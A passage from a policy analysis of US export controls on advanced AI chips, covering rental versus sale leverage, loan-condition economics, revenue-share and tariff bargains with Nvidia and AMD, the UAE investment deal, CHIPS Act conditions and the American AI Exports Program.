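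Running a finished model is different, because it takes computing power for as long as people use the model. If the rental stops, so does the service, unless the customer finds other chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by training at home and running their models overseas. That would move abroad the part of the work that a shutdown can interrupt. Renting therefore leaves the US with more control than selling, because the US can hinder the next training run and the everyday use of a model, but it cannot recall a model the customer has already trained.

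By late 2026 US officials were treating rentals mainly as a loophole in export controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule for closing it. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, according to Rogelberg. Huang had an interest in saying so, because a ban on sales makes little sense if customers can get the same thing by renting. Most of the rentals under discussion were in third countries, and US export rules did not require anyone to vet the customers. RAND's version, with American providers and compulsory checks, has not been tried.

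### When a customer accepts a lender's condition

A lender has less control than a cloud operator because the borrower holds the chips. But it can attach conditions to a cheap loan, such as a promise not to serve certain users. Dean Ball, the main staff author of a US executive order on exporting American AI technology, has warned that the US could subsidise data centres abroad through development loans and then find them running Chinese models, according to AI Frontiers.

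The borrower will accept a loan condition only if it costs less than the loan saves compared with the next best source of money.

Suppose a company wants $1 billion of chips and would repay the money in equal yearly instalments over five years. A bank would charge 10 percent, and a government lender offers 6 percent with conditions. To find the instalments, divide the loan by the value today of $1 a year for five years, which at an interest rate r is

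a(r) = (1 − (1 + r)^−5) ÷ r

This comes to 3.79 at 10 percent and 4.21 at 6 percent. The yearly payments are then about $263.8 million to the bank or $237.4 million to the government lender, a difference of $26.4 million. Valued at the 10 percent that the company would otherwise pay, the saving is worth

$26.4 million × 3.79 ≈ $100 million

today. The company would gladly let inspectors see its records if that cost $2 million a year. It would not give up a customer that brings in $40 million a year in profit, unless it could replace most of that income.

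The value of the government's 6 percent loan depends heavily on what the company could get elsewhere:

| Best rate elsewhere | Saving per year | Value of the saving today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5% | $3 million | $13 million |
| 10% | $26 million | $100 million |
| 15% | $61 million | $204 million |

To a company that could borrow at 10 percent, even an interest-free loan would be worth only $242 million, less than a quarter of the price of the chips. A lender that wants a bigger concession has to give money away or be the only one willing to lend.

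A licence refusal blocks the whole purchase. If the chips would earn the company $1.5 billion in today's money after running costs, a refusal costs it $500 million, minus whatever it could make with the next best source of computing. If it has no such source, BIS could demand conditions costing almost $500 million in exchange for a licence, five times as much as the lender could. The loan matters more when the purchase is close to breaking even. If the chips would earn only $950 million, the company would buy them at 6 percent interest but not at 10 percent. Even at 6 percent, it would refuse any condition that cost more than $50 million.

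A company may also accept a loan condition it does not intend to keep. Suppose keeping the promise would cost it $150 million, while breaking the promise carries a one-in-ten chance of a $500 million loss. The expected cost of breaking the promise is $50 million, so the company takes the loan and breaks it. A signed condition is therefore weak evidence that a company will change its behaviour unless the lender can detect and punish a breach.

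### Four customers

A cash-rich cloud company can pay from its own funds or borrow at close to the lowest rates available. A loan half a percentage point cheaper would save it about $13 million on $1 billion of chips, so it would change little about its business to get one. It may find it harder to get the chips than to finance them. The think tank IFP notes that Oracle's Larry Ellison described a 2024 dinner with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk as "begging for GPUs". An American company needs no export licence to buy chips for use at home, so a licence refusal matters only for its data centres abroad.

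A sovereign fund, which invests a state's money, has even less need of a loan. But it needs a licence to put the chips in Saudi Arabia, however wealthy it is. Almost all of the US government's leverage over such a buyer comes from the licence.

A neocloud that depends on debt is much more likely to accept a lender's conditions. For a company that would otherwise pay 15 percent, CoreWeave's highest rate, the 6 percent loan in the example is worth $204 million, enough to cover thorough customer checks and perhaps the loss of some customers. If nobody else will lend, the loan is worth as much as the purchase, and a refusal by the lender blocks the purchase, as a refusal by BIS would. The neocloud is the only one of these four customers for which financing terms could determine who gets chips.

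Cheap credit is no use to a Chinese developer that cannot get an export licence, because it has no purchase to finance. "Money has never been the problem for us," said DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, in a remark quoted by IFP. He said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He was speaking for one well-funded company, and less wealthy Chinese start-ups may well be short of money too. But Tencent's Japanese deal also suggests that the constraint was chips rather than money, since the company spent $1.2 billion on access to chips in another country.

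Such a developer would accept much harsher terms for a rental than for a loan, since a rental gives it the computing power itself. But it would accept them only because it cannot buy the chips. If Nvidia could freely sell it Blackwells, it could refuse a cloud company's inspections and buy its own chips. RAND's plan therefore gets much of its leverage from the export ban. In a related point, AI Frontiers warns that large sales of hardware alone would undermine the security advantages of renting.

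### What would change the result

When chips are scarce, the US can refuse an export licence with little loss of sales, because Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else. IFP observed in April 2025 that several firms were willing to buy each chip Nvidia produced. Scarcity also makes some loan conditions easier to accept, since a neocloud that gives up its Chinese customers can quickly rent the machines to others. A loan cannot relieve the shortage, so a lender that can also supply chips, as Nvidia can, may ask a borrower for much more than the interest saving would justify.

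Competition among lenders reduces what any of them can demand. If a foreign bank offered the company in the example an unconditional loan at 7 percent, the government's 6 percent loan would be worth only $27 million more than the bank's, instead of $100 million.

Rival chips weaken a licence refusal in much the same way, because a customer who is refused loses only the American chip's advantage over the best substitute. That advantage was large in 2025. IFP put Huawei's 910C at about 60 percent of the H100's performance at running models, and Huawei could not make nearly enough of them. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei's roadmap has no chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Tan reports a concern that strict customer checks could lead data centres in third countries to buy Chinese chips instead, but Chinese suppliers have few to export.

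Refusing the lender's condition costs a company much more if the lender's approval also brings an export licence, because the company then loses the purchase as well as the cheap loan. If its chips would have earned $1.5 billion, it loses $600 million by refusing, instead of $100 million. The licence accounts for the extra $500 million, so five-sixths of the agreement's power comes from the licence rather than the financing.

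### The case for selling

Some supporters of chip sales believe that selling also gives the US influence, because customers come to depend on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the aim of allowing H20 sales was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Developers who write their software for CUDA find it hard to switch, and each chip that Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off supply would push China to develop its own chips more effectively, which would weaken American leadership. Rhodium Group describes the resulting policy as a "sliding scale", in which the US allows better chips as Huawei's improve.

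Such dependence would affect what Chinese developers buy next, but not what they do with the chips they already have. To use it as leverage, the US would have to be ready to stop selling, and it would need the licence system to do so.

Just Security doubts that the dependence would last. Google DeepMind moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's own, and Anthropic shifted most of its computing to Amazon's and Google's chips, although neither company had a political reason to leave Nvidia. Switching would be harder for a Chinese developer, because Google and Amazon have good chips and can get them made in quantity. But China has been preparing to switch. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei is working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its chips. Huawei made a similar transition in phones, where its operating system ran Android apps until the company was ready to drop them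 in 2024. A sliding scale also rewards China for supporting Huawei, since each improvement in Huawei's chips obliges the US to offer better ones.

Chip sales also don't seem to bring customers to American AI models. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on US hardware in 2024. The following year, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Nvidia chips can run anyone's models, whereas a telecoms company that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software with it.

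After the US agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to a June 2026 Brookings account. Sales cannot create dependence if the buyer's government blocks them. The refusal might also mean that Chinese officials took the risk of dependence seriously, in which case Lutnick's theory was sound but stating it publicly was a mistake.

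In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) accept that some sales will go ahead. They argue that the rules should focus on keeping America's total computing power ahead of China's, whereas current rules focus on keeping China's chips a generation behind. The number of chips would then matter as well as their quality, and rented chips would presumably have to count too.

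This kind of reasoning is not enough to establish how often financing conditions work, because the rates buyers could get elsewhere and what a condition would cost them are mostly private. Nor is it enough to predict whether a US administration would cut off a large, paying Chinese customer at the risk of losing rare earth supplies. Resolving the dispute over dependence would partly require knowing how hard China would have pushed its own chips without the US controls of October 2022, which nobody can observe.

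## Export licences granted in return for revenue or investment

Since May 2025 the Trump administration has asked for revenue or investment in return for allowing exports of advanced AI chips. It sought a share of what Nvidia and AMD earned in China, and it obtained a promise from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to invest in American data centres. These bargains are the closest thing to a test of financial terms backed by the power to refuse a licence, although none of the money was a loan to the buyer. The terms could have decided which customers got chips, or only set a price for customers officials had already chosen. They could also have had little to do with customers and served to raise revenue or attract investment.

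### Fifteen percent of H20 revenue

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the H20 in China. AMD would pay the same share of its revenue from the MI308, a comparable chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

Nvidia told investors later that month that it had received some H20 licences and that officials expected 15 percent of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The arrangement was therefore an informal understanding between officials and the companies seeking licences, rather than a tax passed by Congress or a charge in BIS's rules.

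Critics raised two legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports as a tax because it rose with the value of the cargo and not with the exporter's use of the harbour. A share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods exported.

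The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. The government could also have argued that the companies had agreed to pay, and that chips shipped directly from Asia to China never leave an American state. The shipping argument might overcome the constitutional objection, but it doesn't address the ban on licence fees. A payment is also hard to call voluntary when the government receiving it can block the sale. A court challenge was always unlikely because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences.

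The revenue share involved very little money because Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025. Even if the government was entitled to 15 percent of all of that, its share would be $7.5 million. The payment also did not determine which customers could buy the chip, because the administration had already agreed in July to resume H20 licences, before it announced the revenue share.

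### A 25 percent tariff on the H200

The administration gave the next payment a firmer legal basis. Trump called it a 25 percent share when he announced the H200 sales in December 2025, but the government collects it as an import tariff. He imposed the tariff in January 2026 under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. It applies to a narrow group of advanced chips, with exemptions for those meant for American data centres. The law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, in *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs*, discusses the tariffs together with the relaxed licensing policy for China that BIS issued the same month.

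TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the US can tax the chips as imports only if they enter the country first. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the deal sent them through the United States so that the government could collect the 25 percent. Under the January rule, the stated reason for this route was security, because the chips had to be tested in the US before export.

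Charging the money as an import tax answers the objection about licence fees fairly well, because the importer owes it to customs and not to BIS. It answers the constitutional objection less well, because these chips, unlike the H20s, do leave from an American state. An opponent could argue that a tax on goods that enter the country only to be sent out again is in effect an export tax.

The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. If customs valued those chips at their sale price and they all entered the US that quarter, the tariff would have come to

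$2.4 billion × 25% = $600 million

The government has not published a figure that confirms this. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the deal, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and BIS had just announced its rule on remote access. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reports the halt, which came while the US approvals were still in place.

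China's government had been the main obstacle for months. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would cover only 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 a chip. At that price, 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sold, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

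The tariff does not seem to have deterred buyers. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server was offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Customers willing to pay that would be unlikely to give up because of a 25 percent tariff, even if Nvidia passed all of it on to them. The tariff only raised the price, at the same rate for every buyer. US officials chose the ten companies, and Beijing then decided how many chips could enter.

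The same three internet companies also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That is more than 14 times the quarter's licensed sales. These cards needed no licence under the export rules, so the US could not demand payment for one.

### Matching investment from the Gulf

The bargain with the UAE was much larger and involved investment instead of revenue. In March 2025 the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The two governments signed an AI agreement that May, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the White House said the UAE would build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as" those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to bring its security regulations closer to those of the US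 and to prevent diversion.

In return, the US planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, according to *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. An earlier version of the plan was for about 100,000 a year. The report describes the investment term as a dollar of investment for each dollar of chips received, which differs from the White House's description. The two versions could give quite different totals because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. The governments have not published a formula.

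Whichever version applies, it is unclear how much of the investment is new. The research group Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre planned for Abu Dhabi at $37.9 billion. Matching the whole planned five-gigawatt campus at the same cost per gigawatt would take about $190 billion, less than 14 percent of what the UAE had promised to invest two months before the AI agreement. As of October 2025, the UAE had not broken that promise down into specific projects, so it could presumably count investments it would have made anyway.

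An investment also costs the payer much less than a tariff of the same size. On $1 billion of chips, a 25 percent tariff takes $250 million from the buyer and seller for good. A sovereign fund that puts a matching $1 billion into an American data centre still owns the asset. If the fund earns 8 percent a year there and could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the condition costs it $20 million a year. If the data centre earns at least as much as the alternative, the condition costs it nothing.

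The first licences under the agreement came in autumn 2025. NDTV reports that they covered several billion dollars' worth of chips and came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching sum. They went to American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, rather than to G42. In November, Microsoft announced that it would send Nvidia's top chips to the UAE as part of its $15.2 billion investment there, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). The UAE's investment plans therefore affected the timing of the licences, but American companies received them first because of their nationality.

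Within weeks, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* also authorised two local companies, G42 and the state-backed Saudi company Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not specify. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so each approval was enough for about 7 percent of a gigawatt.

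Deliveries have been slower than the announcements. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI still listed no operating computing power at the Abu Dhabi site in November 2026, but its latest satellite image was a year old, and it expected the first 200 megawatts to be running by December. In Saudi Arabia, Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, its latest plan with Nvidia is to deploy around 27,000, or 4.5 percent of that number, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

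### The UAE's move to licence-free access

In July 2026 BIS largely stopped deciding shipment by shipment for the UAE's main buyers. The new rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the following organisations receive advanced AI chips in the country without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies
- G42 and Core42
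- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list. The Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days on requests to join it. BIS said it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, the two firms must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. The condition does not depend on how much the firms pay, and seems aimed at bringing them under American jurisdiction.

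The investment bargain made it easier for G42 to get chips, but the rule leaves in place the separate controls on forbidden uses and users. Those now include the November 2026 rule on remote access, so G42 would still need a licence for chips it planned to use to give a Chinese company remote access above that rule's threshold.

The change took away some of the US's leverage over the investment. NDTV had reported in 2025 that the timing of further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed. Officials who thought the money was late could delay the next licence. Now they would have to remove a company from the list or wait for G42's approval to expire. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former Commerce Department official as saying that the change ends debate within the administration over such licences.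 The licences had been contentious partly because companies like G42 might serve Chinese customers.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the change first by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS then said the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investment. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward for the UAE's support in the war.

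These motives are very difficult to tell apart with so few countries. The White House put Saudi investment agreements at $600 billion in May 2025, less than half the UAE's $1.4 trillion, and Saudi Arabia did not get licence-free access. That would fit selling access to the highest bidder and rewarding wartime help equally well. Qatar fits the first explanation less well, because the White House valued its agreements at $1.2 trillion, twice the Saudi figure, yet the November 2025 approvals did not include a Qatari company. Money was apparently not enough to win approval, unless Qatar had not asked for chips on that scale.

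Outsiders also see only the bargains that governments choose to announce. There is no public case of a buyer that met every security condition, declined to invest in the US and was then refused a licence. Several such refusals would be much better evidence than the announced bargains, and would suggest that investment is a real condition of access rather than something a rich ally could easily add to a deal it was going to get anyway.

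### The worldwide draft of March 2026

The administration briefly considered offering every country something like the Gulf terms. According to a summary by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Bloomberg reported on March 5, 2026 that officials were drafting a rule requiring American approval for chip shipments to any foreign destination. In a statement quoted by the technology site 3DTested, the Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in its Middle East agreements.

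The demands increased with the size of the order. The table combines accounts by the technology site Tom's Hardware and the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, who describe a document that Reuters had seen. The numbers refer to Nvidia's GB300 or similar chips.

| Size of the order or installation | What the draft would have required |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 chips | A simplified review, with possible exemptions |
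| Up to 100,000 | Clearance before applying for a licence, disclosure of business activities, and assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more, run by one company in one country | An arrangement between governments, security assurances and a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure |

An exemption at the bottom of the scale would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to run software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. Alper and Nellis also report that Saudi Arabia had already had to give government assurances in order to buy advanced chips. The accounts do not fully agree on the number of chips at which each requirement began. Tom's Hardware mentions direct dealings between governments only at 200,000 chips.

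On this reading, the investment requirement would have applied only to the largest buyers, after they had passed the checks required for smaller orders. G42, with a planned share of 100,000 chips a year, would have reached the 200,000-chip threshold in its second year. A company that wanted 50,000 chips would have needed an assurance from its government but no investment. The requirement could still have limited some companies' growth. A start-up in a poor country could perhaps get its government to sign an assurance, but neither of them could easily finance an American data centre. A richer company might have stayed just below 200,000 chips, or split the installation between two firms if BIS did not count them together.

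BIS withdrew the draft before formally issuing it, as an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes. The later rules dropped the general investment requirement. The July rule covered only the UAE, and the November rule required no investment. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some officials wanted in early 2026, but not of how buyers would have responded.

### Supporters and critics

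Supporters see the deals as a way to keep foreign customers on American technology and get something in return. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East". He expected American cloud companies to own and operate most of the advanced chips in the UAE, which would let the US see more of how customers used them. The Middle East Institute says that the first approvals, though modest, created a legal mechanism for much larger ones.

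The argument about keeping China out depends on how much China could have sold. NDTV reports that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE a few thousand older chips, plus remote access to better ones in China. Sacks took this as a reason to move faster. Other officials thought it showed that Huawei had little to offer, in which case the US could have held out for better terms. Some of them felt that the US had raised the planned volume from 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 without getting enough in return, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions. Their complaint seems fair on the public record, although the unpublished conditions on G42 and Humain may have filled some of the gaps.

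Others object to accepting any money in exchange for a security risk. A 25 percent tariff does not make a chip safer if it is too dangerous for the customer to have, and there is no security reason to charge the tariff if the chip is safe enough. Technopolis News reports that the H200 route infuriated those who wanted to deny Chinese labs computing power. Supporters could reply that many exports fall between those extremes, and that the country taking the risk should share in the profit. That is a reasonable argument for collecting revenue, but it does not show that the payment works as a safeguard.

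The UAE deal also raised questions about who benefits. Freifeld reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Neither the purchase nor the investment proves that the money influenced a licence, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out when officials negotiate terms in private.

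The AI Diffusion Rule had favoured close allies because they were allies, but the March draft covered every foreign destination. A Japanese or German company would apparently have had to seek assurances from its government for a large order, and offer investment for a very large one. The US would have learned more about large data centres abroad, but friendly governments would have had a reason to look for other suppliers.

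These bargains also give the government a reason to approve licences. Licensing 100,000 H200s for China at $25,000 a chip would bring the Treasury about $625 million, a small sum for the US government. A matching data centre may be harder to turn down, because it brings construction jobs to a particular state, whose politicians would have reason to complain if a refused licence put the project at risk.

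## Conditions on public money: the CHIPS Act and export credit

In the licence bargains, companies and foreign governments offered the United States money in return for permission. With subsidies and export credit, the US government gives or lends the money and asks for promises in return. It has two main programmes of this kind for chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the US. The American AI Exports Program helps American companies sell AI systems abroad, partly by referring them to federal lenders. Both have detailed conditions, but nearly all of them apply to the companies that make or sell the chips.

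### What the CHIPS Act pays for

Congress provided $39 billion in the CHIPS Act for chip manufacturing, most of which the Commerce Department awards as grants. Companies receive their grants in stages as they meet construction and production targets. In November 2024, for instance, TSMC won up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories.

The Act also lets the department use up to $6 billion of the money to support up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees. The $6 billion covers the government's expected losses, so each dollar set aside supports about $12.50 of lending. TSMC's award included up to $5 billion in loans.

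Any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim the tax credit without competing for it. The credit began at 25 percent of eligible costs, and in July 2025 Congress raised it to 35 percent for facilities that enter service after 2025. At the new rate, a company that spends $10 billion on eligible costs gets a $3.5 billion credit, which can exceed what it would get as a grant.

### What the recipients promise

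For ten years after an award, the recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking in a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under a Commerce Department rule of September 2023, adding more than 5 percent to an existing factory's capacity counts as material. A subsidised company with a factory in Nanjing processing 20,000 wafers a month, for example, could raise that factory's capacity to 21,000.

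The limits are looser for older chips, such as processors of the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. Existing factories that make them can expand by up to about 10 percent. A company can also build a new factory if at least 85 percent of its output goes into products used in the country where the factory is located.

Recipients also may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. These entities include companies on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign firms.

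A company that breaks either promise may have to repay the whole award. The amount does not shrink over time, so TSMC would have as much of its grant at stake in the ninth year as in the first. Under a separate ten-year rule, a company that expands in a country of concern has to repay the tax credit.

These are strong conditions by the standards of public finance. The recipients are large companies with factories in the United States, so the government can find them and recover the money. A new production line in China is also hard to hide. The remaining question is whether the conditions affect who buys the chips.

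### Do the CHIPS terms reach the buyer?

The CHIPS Act's conditions hardly restrict whom a funded company can make chips for. The limit on expansion concerns where the company builds its factories. The limit on joint research is slightly more relevant, because a foundry works closely with its customers on each new chip, but the 2023 rule exempts the engineering needed to make a product for a customer. TSMC could therefore accept an order from a Chinese chip designer without breaking its CHIPS Act commitments, although BIS's foundry rules would block an order for an advanced AI chip.

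Only the 85 percent test depends on where the chips end up. It allows a subsidised company to build an older-generation factory in China only if most of the factory's output stays there.

Other companies make Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so a promise about building factories has little effect on either firm. Nvidia and AMD choose their customers, and the CHIPS Act has no rule like the priority for American buyers that the GAIN AI Act would have imposed. Server makers and neoclouds that buy chips from a subsidised factory also make no promise to the Commerce Department.

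The one real exception is a subsidy meant to secure chips for the government itself. In September 2024 Intel won up to $3.2 billion under a programme called Secure Enclave to make chips for the US military and intelligence agencies. Officials can therefore write a subsidy that names a buyer, but they did not do so for commercial AI chips.

The subsidies may have a larger effect through supply. If new American factories eventually ease the shortage, customers in any country who are at the back of Nvidia's queue will get chips sooner. Some recent money has gone to other parts of the industry, though. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) describes up to $389 million in research awards for energy semiconductors.

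### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the government turned most of its support for Intel into shares. It agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of about 10 percent. CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received supplied $5.7 billion, and the Secure Enclave program supplied $3.2 billion. Intel had already received another $2.2 billion in grants.

The agreement gives the government little say over Intel, even though it makes the government an owner rather than a donor. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. That term discourages Intel from selling its factories but does not limit who can buy what they make.

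The deal that made the government a large shareholder in Intel also removed some earlier conditions. Intel no longer had to meet the project milestones in its grant agreement, and the government gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion or share in profits from it. Limits on expanding in certain countries stayed in place.

As a shareholder, the government profits if Intel wins more foundry customers. Officials could use that as a reason to press American chip designers to have Intel make their chips. Such pressure might change who manufactures AI chips, but it would give officials no new way to decide who receives them.

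### From an executive order to 33 packages

The American AI Exports Program deals more directly with buyers because its purpose is to sell abroad. President Trump ordered it on July 23, 2025 in Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to invite proposals from consortia of companies. Under the order, the proposals the department selects are to receive priority access to federal financing, according to the department's October 2025 request for public comment in the Federal Register.

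The department opened its formal call for proposals on April 1, 2026. That was more than five months after the executive order's October deadline, according to IFP. Consortia had submitted 78 applications when the call closed on June 30, according to *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports.

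On November 16 the department named the first 33 packages, 42 percent of the number that had applied. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes them as a "menu" that American commercial diplomats will offer to foreign governments and companies. The department calls these packages "designated". It had already renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after a presidential order in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

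### What a package must contain

The detailed terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "full-stack" package must cover five layers:

- Hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- Systems for processing and labelling data
- AI models
- Security for the models and systems
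- Applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

A customer does not have to buy all five. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for support on a single deal without offering the full stack.

Each consortium needs an American lead company. Foreign firms can join, but no member, subcontractor or local partner may have its main office in a country of concern or be majority-owned by one. Companies that own the AI models must normally be at least 51 percent American-owned. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, a qualifying American company can meet the ownership test by adapting and supporting the model, but the department will not accept a model from a Chinese developer. This exclusion addresses Dean Ball's fear, mentioned earlier, that the US might pay for data centres that end up running Chinese models. However, it applies to what the consortium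 supplies and may not stop a customer from downloading a Chinese model later.

At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should also come from the US. This could be difficult for a package built around Nvidia's chips, because the call counts value from American manufacturing and TSMC still makes many of those chips in Taiwan. The department treats 51 percent as a presumption, so it can accept less if it considers the package in the national interest. It can also let a foreign company supply most of the hardware, or the AI model, for a package sold in that company's home country. The call labels such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal's account of the programme instead used "national champions" for the American firms.

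### How the programme judges foreign buyers

The rules are much less detailed about who may buy. In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should create a "trusted partner" scheme for foreign companies and countries, and what criteria those partners should meet. The law firm Baker Botts later described the programme as giving approved packages to "trusted foreign buyers". But the April call sets no ownership test, security standard or customer check for buyers.

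A consortium can apply before it has a buyer. It must name a target country or region and describe its system for complying with export rules. The call also includes questions about end users, but the answers can be preliminary because the consortium may not know them yet. The department considers end-user risk as part of its general judgement about the national interest.

In practice, the main check on the buyer is the one BIS makes when someone applies for a licence. Where no licence is needed, as for many buyers in France, the only checks may be those the seller or lender chooses to make.

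This arrangement is defensible because BIS already has the staff and legal power to examine buyers, and a separate test could add delay or produce conflicting answers. But the government gives up a chance to ask for more than the licence rules require. IFP had proposed that every large package include customer checks, cybersecurity standards and anti-smuggling measures, with closer tracking of chips in riskier countries.

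### What designation is worth

A designated package can get help from American diplomats, priority in licence reviews and a referral to federal lenders. The call promises only "one or more" of a list of benefits, and only when officials judge this to be in the US interest. It does not guarantee a licence, a loan, insurance or a sale. Companies outside the programme can still get government support.

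Priority review helps only when a sale needs a licence. It would have been of little use in Brazil or Indonesia until November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent there. IFP had recommended both countries as priorities for the programme because American and Chinese firms compete there for influence. So within three days of naming its packages, the Commerce Department made it harder to deliver chips to two of the markets where they might matter most, and made priority review more useful.

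Even there, the benefit is uneven, since American cloud companies are largely exempt from the new requirement and don't need a faster review. For a Brazilian company, a quicker answer could be worth more than a cheaper loan, because chips lose value during the delay and a competitor may open first. But designation only speeds up the decision and doesn't change the grounds for refusal.

Some packages may involve few exported chips. According to Stan, Salesforce's package offers AI agents on the company's own cloud, which runs on US infrastructure, and the company already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A foreign ministry that subscribes would get access to AI software without necessarily receiving any advanced AI chips.

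### How federal export finance works

The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) helps foreign customers buy American goods. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in projects abroad that serve American development or foreign policy aims. They have several ways of taking on risk:

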